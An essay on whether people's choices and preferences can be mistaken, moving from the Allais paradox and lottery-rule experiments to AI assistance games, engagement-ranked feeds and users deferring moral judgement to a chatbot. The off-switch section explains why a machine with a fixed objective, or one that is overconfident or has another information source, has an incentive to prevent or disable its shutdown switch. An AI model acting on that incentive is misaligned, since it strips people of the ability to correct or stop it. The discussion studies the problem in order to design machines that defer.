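At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some imaginary gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In the version that Savage later published, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
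| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. It seems foolish to risk a certain fortune, but if a fortune is unlikely anyway, one may as well try for the bigger one. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. If you ignore those tickets, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between Gambles 3 and 4. Under Savage's own *sure-thing principle*, people should ignore outcomes that will be the same whatever they choose, so he had broken a rule of his theory. He changed his mind and preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

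*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) quotes Savage's comment that he had "corrected an error". He granted that in one sense preferences can't be in error, because they are entirely subjective, but thought that in a subtler sense they can. Hume would have accepted only the first claim, since Savage had no false belief about the tickets. Savage had found a conflict between his preferences and a rule he accepted. Allais thought the rule was wrong, and that a reasonable person could care about certainty for its own sake.

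### Choosing rules and then breaking them

Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether other people would side with Savage. They recruited 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and first offered them rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was that anyone who picks A over B, and B over C, should pick A over C. A subject could let the rule make a later choice for her, for real money, or make it herself. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries, so she had to judge the rule without knowing the exact prizes. The experimenters also offered control rules that required the opposite, such as picking C over A in the same situation. Someone who just liked following rules, or wanted to please the experimenters, would presumably have accepted these too.

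On average, about 85 per cent of subjects accepted a standard rule and about 10 per cent accepted an opposite one. The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries with stated prizes, many of which came from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules. Accepting a rule didn't make subjects more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

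Finally, each subject saw the rules she had accepted next to the choices that broke them. She could change her lottery choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The table gives the percentage of violations that subjects handled in each way. In the small remainder, they did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed lotteries | Gave up rule | Left conflict |
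|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Anyone who picks A over B once always does | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Anyone who picks A from A, B and C also picks it from A and B | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C means A over C | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share with another shared part doesn't change the choice | 55 | 0 | 41 |
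| Independence | Mixing A and B equally with a third lottery doesn't change the choice between them | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six standard rules | | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| All opposite rules | | 20 | 35 | 33 |

When subjects resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and a standard rule, they changed their choices about four times in five. When the rule was the opposite of a standard one, they changed their choices only about a third of the time and otherwise gave up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subject's own standards, but they do not claim that all are. Their conclusion seems fair for someone who asked for a rule, broke it, and then changed her choice when she saw the conflict.

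The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some subjects may have wanted the rule in general but not in that case. Others were probably tired. In a second version of the experiment, which charged subjects a dollar to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. Dominance was the most popular rule, accepted by 90 per cent of subjects, yet they were least likely to correct their choices when they broke it. They may not have seen how it applied to the lotteries.

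Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, focusing on the independence rule. Savage's first preferences break this rule too, although branch independence is closer to his principle. The contrast disappeared in this experiment, because participants changed their lotteries to fit the rule in 31 per cent of violations and did the same for its opposite. They also took a test that psychologists use to measure how much people stop and think, in which the questions have tempting wrong answers. Those with below-average scores changed their lotteries about twice as often as they gave up the independence rule, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that more reflective people are more inclined to agree with Savage.

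### Breaking a rule on purpose

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They objected that the first analysis treated each decision as independent, although one person had often made several, and that it gave more weight to rules with more lottery questions. After correcting for both problems, they still found that subjects overall were more likely to change their lottery choices to fit a standard rule than an opposite one. But when they tested each rule separately, the difference was reliable only for transitivity and for independence of irrelevant alternatives.

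They then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had accepted and broken the standard rule changed their lottery choices to correct an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect is real for this rule, but smaller than before. However, 51 per cent of participants accepted the opposite rule, which is hard to explain unless many of them weren't reading carefully.

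Finding no difference for the other four rules does not show that people reject them. Subjects corrected 79 per cent of their violations of consistency, but too few had accepted its opposite for much of a comparison. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who break the more complicated rules may not recognise what they have done even when someone explains it, and that people who break independence are rejecting that rule. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since it is hard to reject a rule that one hasn't understood.

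They base the second explanation partly on Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people arguments instead of abstract rules. In one experiment, 147 students made a pair of choices like Savage's. Those who had broken the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Then everyone chose again. The share of students who broke the principle was about 41 per cent both before and after the arguments.

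Humphrey and Kruse take this as support for Allais, but more students changed their choices than the totals suggest. Of the 60 who broke the principle at first, 32 followed it the second time, so the argument for it persuaded more than half of them. But 33 of the other 87 switched from following it to breaking it. At first, students broke the principle in both directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 broke it in the way Allais defends and only 11 in the other way, for which nobody had offered an argument. Reflection seems to have removed many choices with no obvious reason behind them, while leaving people divided between Savage and Allais.

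Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the earlier design so that subjects could see why someone might want to break a rule. In one of their choices, a random number decides which column pays:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

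Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 62 per cent chance of at least €9 and the second only 58 per cent, so the dominance rule requires choosing the first. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose the first gets nothing and knows she could have had €30. A person who hates this kind of regret might prefer the second lottery even after understanding the rule.

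The main analysis covers 237 subjects, each of whom considered four rules. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as a mistake if the subject ended up wanting the rule and changed her choices to fit it. They count it as intended if she ended up not wanting the rule and still broke it. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these definitions, and about 70 per cent of those were intended. In most of the remaining cases, subjects had not broken the rule.

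The method classifies subjects who change nothing differently depending on whether they first accepted the rule. Suppose a subject didn't accept a rule because she never really understood it, broke it without noticing, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything. Her violation counts as intended. If she had accepted the rule and been just as inattentive, her case would count as unclear. Herweg and colleagues point out that in 29 per cent of the intended cases the subject changed her mind about the rule between the first stage and the last, so tiredness can't explain all of them. In the other 71 per cent, some subjects may simply have stopped paying attention.

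### Consistent choices about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices that would determine their yearly spending in retirement. The students faced the same gambles in several forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same final chances. Many chose differently depending on the form.

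The experimenters put two conflicting choices side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to differ, without naming a rule. They also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed, to see how often people change an answer just because they are asked about it. Benjamin and colleagues report the results for 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later. These students made conflicting choices agree 46 per cent of the time, but revised choices that already agreed only 1.9 per cent of the time. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and cases in which their choices went round in a circle fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible.

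One exception was the principle that a safe option somebody has already turned down shouldn't affect what she chooses later. Students broke it about 14 per cent of the time at both the start and the end, perhaps because they were thinking about how they would feel if they lost money after giving up a safe income. This fits Herweg and colleagues' suggestion that regret is one reason people stand by choices that break a rule.

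Students could also have become more consistent within a session just by making their answers fit together. If they were uncovering preferences they already had, their final choices in the two sessions should have agreed much better than their first ones did. Agreement rose only from 68.1 to 72.2 per cent. Students who revised a choice also had to say why. In about 46 per cent of the answers, they said the first choice had been a mistake, as Savage said of his. In another 38 per cent, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. In those cases reflection seems to have produced a new preference, and the experiment does not show that it was a better one.

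### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the experimenters counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked what people do when they break a rule they have accepted. Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had never accepted it, and they are naturally more likely to break it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues removed those people from their own data, the share of clear-cut violations that counted as intended fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule:

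| Rule | All subjects | Only those who had accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

An adviser needs the right-hand column to help people live by their own principles, and the left-hand column to find out whether everybody shares those principles.

This doesn't close the gap, though. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, subjects who resolved a conflict with transitivity gave up the rule only about 7 per cent of the time, far below 43 per cent. One possible cause is that the opposite rules made the standard ones look more sensible than they would have alone. The German experiment had no opposite rules, and acceptance ranged from 83 per cent for dominance to 40 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues also used more neutral language, calling each rule a "choice assistant",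 and let subjects reconsider all the choices that fell under a rule together. Somebody who sees that she has broken a rule repeatedly may decide that she doesn't believe in it, whereas she may see a single violation as a slip. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Herweg and colleagues also tested whether the way they displayed the lotteries mattered. They gave 112 further subjects a plain list of prizes and chances, which didn't show what each lottery would pay when the other one won. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, most clear-cut violations were still intended. But nobody broke the dominance rule, which 52 per cent of subjects had broken at least once in the other displays. The plain list makes it obvious which lottery is better, but it also leaves out the comparison that causes regret. So we can't tell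 from the experiment whether the subjects who broke the rule had missed the dominance or had seen it and cared more about regret.

Most people seem to see breaking transitivity as a mistake once they have accepted the rule, at least in simple cases. There is much weaker evidence that they see breaking independence the same way. Humphrey and Kruse's students remained divided over the related sure-thing principle after reading a clear argument about it. Someone who tried to help people by correcting all their violations would therefore be overruling some of those people.

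### Thinking too much about jam

All these experiments judge reflection by whether people's choices agree with one another or with a rule. But Ana could make all her choices fit a plan to become a lawyer and still be choosing the wrong life. Testing whether reflection improves her preferences requires some measure of quality besides consistency.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler examined how analysing the reasons for a preference affects its agreement with expert judgement. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' rankings, with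 an average correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The average correlation for the students who had analysed their reasons was 0.11.

In a second study, 243 students chose psychology courses. Some considered their reasons, others rated how every piece of information about every course affected them, and a third group did neither. Both kinds of analysis led students to choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think the two kinds do harm in different ways. Someone who has to give reasons notices what is easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then gives it too much weight. Someone who rates every detail tends to find good and bad in everything, so the options seem more alike.

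Disagreeing with experts isn't necessarily a mistake. If a student enjoys a very sweet jam that the tasters disliked, their ranking doesn't show that she would be better off with another one. The control group's results help a little, because they suggest that students who simply tasted the jams liked much the same ones as the experts. Analysing their reasons therefore apparently moved students away from their own first impressions as well as from the experts' ranking. An objectivist will still find the comparison with experts more convincing than a subjectivist will. The comparison is also stronger evidence for courses than for jam, because a student can easily find out which jam she enjoys, but before taking a course she can learn a lot from people who know it.

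A later experiment avoided this problem by asking people whether they were pleased with what they had chosen. Wilson and several colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, let students pick a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous one. Students who first thought about their reasons were more likely than the others to take a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. The psychologists argued that it is easier to say what is good about a humorous poster, but that the students' original feelings came back once the poster was on the wall.

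This is better evidence because it relies on the students' own later judgement rather than anyone else's taste, but it is still fairly weak evidence about reflection in general. People may tire of a joke sooner than a painting, whoever picked it, and three weeks is a short time to judge a poster. The jam study was also small by today's standards, so its exact figures deserve little trust.

Other research suggests that the harm depends on the task and the person. *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons worsened people's judgements of advertisements but improved their estimates of uncertain quantities. Wilson and others had earlier found that explaining an attitude disrupts it less in people who know a lot about its object. These results make sense if the harm comes from relying on the reasons one can put into words. People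 who know little about something can give only a few reasons, which may not be the important ones.

Listing reasons for a few minutes is also quite different from the reflection Sidgwick had in mind, which required a person to imagine how each outcome would feel. If Ana wrote out the case for each career, salary and prestige would probably take up most of the page because they are easy to describe. She might leave out how she feels at the end of a day with a class, which is harder to describe. Her weeks in the law office and her evenings of teaching taught her some of what each job feels like. The experiments give her reason to distrust the list, particularly if it contradicts what she felt while doing the work, but not to stop thinking.

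### Purified preferences

Economists have a practical interest in whether people's choices are mistakes. If a woman's pension choices contradict each other, an adviser can't simply give her what she chose. He might try to work out what she would have chosen had she reasoned correctly, and recommend that. Critics call this *preference purification*. Benjamin and colleagues attempt something similar when they look for the choices a person would make after full deliberation and without cognitive error. They cite Railton, whose ideal adviser plays a similar role.

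*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), by Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, objects that the idea treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the agent has neat, stable preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's task is to remove the distortion. But psychologists have found no such agent, and there is little reason to expect one.

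Infante and his colleagues argue that removing people's mistakes in reasoning doesn't guarantee that they will prefer the same thing however the options are displayed. Their clearest example is a man in a cafeteria who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. An economist may say that the display misleads him and ask what he *really* prefers. But even with unlimited attention, memory and powers of reasoning, he might still find cake more tempting when he sees it first. He knows exactly what cake and fruit are and hasn't made any false inference, so there is no error to remove.

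The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that purifying preferences doesn't require a little economist in the head. As Benjamin and colleagues report his view, an economist who purifies preferences gives an account of what matters most to an actual person, one "which the agent can affirm or dispute". The account can be useful without describing a hidden mechanism, much as a biographer can say what somebody cared about most without claiming to have found it in his brain. Hausman adds that the idea has little use if nobody can learn about such preferences from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them.

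This answers the charge about the hidden agent, but it does not resolve the case of the man in the cafeteria. If he agrees with the statement "You really prefer fruit" when he is near the fruit and disagrees when he is near the cake, an account of what matters most to him must include a way to decide which answer to believe.

In *The Econ Within or the Econ Above?* (2023), Lukas Beck distinguishes reasoning well, which is a process, from *structural* rationality, which is whether a person's attitudes fit together. If structural rationality is the standard, a preference needs purifying when it clashes with the person's other attitudes, and we can find the clash without guessing what an imaginary perfect reasoner would conclude. Suppose a man eats whatever food is nearest. If he thinks the position of the food shouldn't decide what he eats, his choices conflict with his own opinion, and he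 has something to correct. If he doesn't mind, he is free to go on eating that way.

This is the most plausible version of the idea, and it describes Savage well. It also fits the students who accepted a rule, broke it, and then changed their choices, because both of the conflicting attitudes were their own. But the aim of making attitudes fit together doesn't settle which one to revise. Savage could have made himself consistent by giving up the sure-thing principle, as Allais would have advised. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did give up the rule, and many left the conflict unresolved. An economist who always corrects the choice and keeps the rule is also assuming either that the rule is right or that it matters more to the person than her choice does, and he would have to ask her which matters more.

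Suppose Ana believes that prestige shouldn't influence her choice of career, and then notices that much of law's attraction for her is its prestige. She could discount that attraction, or she could admit that she cares about prestige more than she had liked to think. Either would make her attitudes consistent. A defender of coherence can also consider what else she believes, for example whether she admires people who chose their work for its prestige. If those beliefs fit both answers equally well, he has no grounds for choosing between them, whereas an objectivist would say that one may still be wrong.

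## Can a machine learn what people value from what they do and say?

An adviser who suspects that prestige is drawing Ana toward law can ask her whether she minds. A program that recommends courses or jobs usually has only a record of what she has chosen, clicked and typed. What it can learn about her values from that record depends on how its designers assume those values affect her behaviour.

### The assistance game

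Engineers usually build a machine to pursue a fixed objective as well as it can. In an *assistance game*, the machine instead tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. The person and the machine get the same payoff, which measures how well the result suits the person, but only she knows what the payoff depends on. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give three principles for such a machine: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

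Suppose Ana has an assistant of this kind, which starts by giving equal probability to her preferring law and her preferring teaching. Its designers assume that she would spend 80 per cent of her free evenings teaching if she preferred teaching as a career, and 40 per cent if she preferred law. After three evenings of teaching in a row, the probability that she prefers teaching is:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) = 0.512 / 0.576 ≈ 0.89

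But if Ana is teaching to improve her law school application, she would teach on most evenings whichever career she preferred, so the probability should have stayed near one half. Observing more evenings would make the error larger.

### Why it can pay to let her decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used an assistance game to work out when a machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective generally has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game the machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

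Suppose the assistant could accept a place at law school in Ana's name. On its estimates, this would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If Ana knows her own mind, she will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad. The expected values are then:

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching off: 0

Letting Ana decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

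Deferring to Ana beats acting by 4, which is the expected loss that her veto prevents. In general, if U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, the incentive to defer is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this result to the theorem about the value of free information. If the machine is already certain, it can learn nothing from the person's decision, and the incentive falls to zero.

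Ana's decision has to depend on what is good for her. If she tossed a coin, letting her decide would be worth only half of 2, and the machine would do better to act at once.

Now suppose that Ana misjudges the proposal with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so letting her decide is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

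This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4, which is the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, the machine does better by deferring only if the person is less likely to be mistaken than it is. If the machine were 95 per cent sure that law school would be good for her, acting would be worth 9, and it would have an incentive to defer only if she were wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child an off switch.

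Making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more often but is less useful. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. The result also depends on the person's decision being the only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

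### When she does not know her own mind

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person whose chance of error depends on how much is at stake. Under their formula, someone who is wrong 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake would be wrong 27 per cent of the time at 5 points and 40 per cent at 2. This describes slips reasonably well, because people usually take more care over large decisions, but it doesn't describe uncertainty about one's own preferences very well. Ana knows what she likes for lunch, but she may be close to guessing about a career, where much more is at stake.

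Her behaviour also may not show how often she is wrong. Suppose the assistant has made many proposals, each worth either +10 or −10 to her, and she has allowed 58 per cent of them. At least three explanations fit this record exactly:

| Proposals that were good for her | How often she misjudged | Proposals she allowed | Value of acting | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 58% | 2 | 5 |
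| 70% | 30% | 58% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 40% | 58% | 8 | 5 |

The machine should ask her each time if the first row is true, and stop asking if the third is. Observing more decisions of the same kind won't show which row is true, because all three predict the same decisions. The designers have to assume how reliable she is or find other evidence, such as whether she is later glad about what she allowed.

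The off-switch game also leaves out the option of waiting, which a good adviser would probably suggest. Suppose Ana is now wrong 45 per cent of the time. Letting her decide now is worth 1.5, so the machine would accept the place without asking her. But if a month in a law office would cut her error rate to 10 per cent, letting her decide afterwards would be worth 5. The month would be worthwhile as long as its drawbacks amounted to less than 3.

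*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, drops the assumption that people know their preferences. In a *bandit* problem, a player chooses repeatedly among options and learns what each is worth only by trying it. In the assistive version, the person is still learning what she likes. The machine sees which option she chooses, but not how much she enjoyed it, and it can pick a different one for her. Chan and colleagues found that someone who chooses well alone is not always easier to help. A woman who returns to a café after every good meal and changes café after every bad one gives up on good cafés too quickly, but the machine can infer from her choices how each meal went. A more patient customer might eat better alone, but the machine could infer less from her choices. The model suits meals better than careers, because it allows for many trials and assumes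 that the person learns something about an option's value to her each time she tries it.

### Noisy and incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the off-switch game so that the machine first learns from the person's choices. In one version, she makes random errors when two options are nearly equal in value to her. If she never erred, deferring to her would always be at least as good as acting. If she does err, the machine has a reason to defer only if it tracks how uncertain its estimate of her preferences is. In 1,000 simulations where the machine learned from 30 noisy choices, a machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred.

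They then consider someone who makes no errors but has two values that she can't measure on a common scale. Suppose law gives Ana 10 points of security and 2 of independence, and teaching gives her 6 and 7. If she has to choose, she must weigh the two values somehow, and her weights may shift from day to day. Law wins 6.8 to 6.4 if she puts a weight of 0.6 on security and 0.4 on independence, but teaching wins 6.5 to 6 if she weighs them equally. She might therefore choose law on Monday and teaching on Tuesday, though nothing she values has changed. A machine built to find a single ranking would treat one of those choices as an error, and if it were certain of its estimate, it would never let her decide.

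Companies that train chatbots often show people two answers and make them pick one. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure flawed from the start, because people can't reply that the answers are incomparable. They are right that a forced choice hides the difference between a firm preference and an arbitrary pick. But their proof doesn't show that a chatbot trained on such choices will avoid supervision, because it concerns a machine that has no uncertainty and calculates the expected value of deferring.

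Their remedy is to let people say that they can't compare two options, and to have the machine learn several values instead of one. Deferring to a person who makes no errors is then never worse than the alternatives. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was strictly better if the machine was uncertain, because with several values the options may be incomparable. The model also still assumes that the person has fixed values for the machine to recover. Ana may not have had such definite values before her weeks in the law office.

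More recent work by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, keeps a similar assumption. They study a person and a machine that interact over many rounds. Their methods let the two earn, in the long run, at least about 63 per cent of the payoff from the best fixed pair of strategies, and they prove that no efficient method can guarantee more, given a standard assumption in computer science. The person's preference may change from round to round, but she always observes it before she acts. The changes also can't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show fundamental limits on what the machine can learn if they do. That is a serious restriction for an assistant that talks to someone every day, because what it recommends this month may affect what she wants next month.

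### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A machine also needs a rule for choosing what to propose. One rule that Benavoli and colleagues compare picks the option that should improve most on what the person has now. Another, which they call "corporate", picks the option she is most likely to accept. When the machine has full information about her preferences and she makes no errors, the corporate rule may propose any option that is even slightly better than what she has. Social media companies often use something closer to the corporate rule, ranking posts by how likely a person is to click, reply or keep watching.

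In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examine what can go wrong when a company infers what people value from their behavior. In their model, each user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and cares about the value of the time spent there. The impulsive self takes the next item if it is tempting enough, whatever the reflective self would prefer. The company sees only how much the user watches.

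A simple version with numbers shows the effect. Suppose Ana opens an app that shows short videos. The first few are worth 3 points each to her reflective self, and after those the rest are worth nothing to it. Every video takes time that she could have spent on something worth 2 points. Once the worthwhile videos have run out, she would like to stop, but each further video tempts her to watch it with probability *p*. She then watches *p*/(1 − *p*) extra videos on average, and her reflective self's welfare is 3 points for each worthwhile video minus 2 points for every video she watches:

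| Version of the app | Worthwhile videos | Extra videos | Total watched | Reflective self's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation (p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some temptation (p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong temptation (p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Some temptation, more good videos | 10 | 1 | 11 | 8 |

Moving from the second version to the third raises her use from 6 videos to 8 and makes her worse off. Moving from the second to the fourth also raises her use but makes her better off. So maximising use lowers her welfare when the added viewing comes from temptation, and raises it when the added viewing comes from videos that are worth more to her than her time. The number of videos she watches doesn't show which has happened. In the third version she would be better off never opening the app, and if she realises this she will delete it, so the company would see her use climb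 from 5 to 6 to 8 and then drop to zero.

The model assumes that the reflective self's welfare is what counts. This is close to Watson's view that a person's values have a standing her cravings lack, and it seems right for someone who regrets how she spent her evening. It is less obviously right for a tired nurse who watches silly videos for an hour, feels rested, and tells herself she ought to have read a novel.

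### What people click and what they say they want

It is hard to test whether real ranking systems exploit an impulsive self, because people choose whom to follow. Someone whose feed is full of angry posts may have chosen to follow the accounts that post them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) describes an audit of Twitter, now X, designed to address this problem.

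They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown her and the ten most recent tweets from accounts she followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying or lingering. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in a random order. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the recent tweets, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers about the recent tweets varied:

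| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Reader's view of her own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of her political opponents | −0.17 |

The effect on anger is moderate and the other effects are fairly small, though regular users see far more than ten tweets. The comparison controls for whom people follow, but someone might still prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts. Milli and colleagues therefore asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so stated and revealed preferences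 differ for political tweets.

One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a timeline for each user from the tweets she said she valued most. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may also have favoured views the user already agreed with. This is a good reason not to treat a stated preference as a considered value. A user might believe, after thinking about it, that she should hear from people who disagree with her, but still say no to each of their tweets when asked about it, and her answers would not reveal that belief.

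Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed young Americans about feeds as a whole. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

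We can't use this study to estimate how many people have such a gap, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded the four who did not. Their analysis covers 20 people aged 19 to 24. They counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of post one coin or none. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, so anyone who spread them evenly would give most posts one coin each. Giving a post one coin is therefore weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid it.

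In the interviews, each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, by 0.67 standard deviations. They put more reliable sources near the top and mixed political views about as much as the engagement feed did.

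People who designed a whole feed for somebody else included opposing views, while people who judged single tweets for themselves may have favoured agreement. The difference fits the idea that general questions bring out considered values better than specific ones do. But the participants may also have wanted to look fair-minded, and it is easier to recommend opposing views to an imaginary person than to read them oneself. The engagement ranking came from the public and not from the participants' own clicks, so the 0.67 doesn't measure a conflict between any one person's values and clicks.

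### A machine that people ask what to value

A feed learns mainly from what people do. People can tell a chatbot what they want in as much detail as they like. This ought to give it better evidence about their values, but people can also ask it what their values should be.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. They count a value judgement as inauthentic if it does not fit the person's own values, meaning lasting principles that guide her across many situations rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone who believes that a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. If a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first,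 her judgement is inauthentic even if she has all the facts right. The same is true if the pressure goes the other way.

A conversation rarely shows someone's lasting principles, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for inauthentic judgements, which they think exists when a person hands moral questions over to the chatbot. They used four levels. At the lowest, Claude helps someone clarify her own values. At the moderate level, she regularly asks for verdicts, for instance on whether she is a good person. At the severe level, she systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude and may say that she trusts only its guidance. Anthropic reports that about 1 in 210 conversations reached the moderate level and about 1 in 2,100 reached the severe level, which would be roughly 700 of the 1.5 million. Users in these conversations typically asked for verdicts on their partners, relatives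 and own behaviour, and seldom argued with the answers.

This is a problem for the off-switch result even if Ana makes no careless errors. Letting her decide was worth 6 because her decision gave the machine information it lacked. If she asks the machine whether to accept the place at law school and does whatever it recommends, her approval only repeats its estimate, and letting her decide is worth 2, the same as if the machine acted at once. If she follows the recommendation half the time and judges correctly for herself the other half, letting her decide is worth 4. She can switch the machine off in every case, but the more she relies on its advice, the less it can learn from whether she does.

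Users seem to like such conversations at the time. Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for inauthentic judgements got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, while those with signs that someone had actually made an inauthentic judgement got a much lower share. Low ratings are to be expected in the second group because one of the signs was an expression of regret, so they don't show that people approve at first and regret it later. The higher ratings in the first group don't have this problem, but people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked for their own view.

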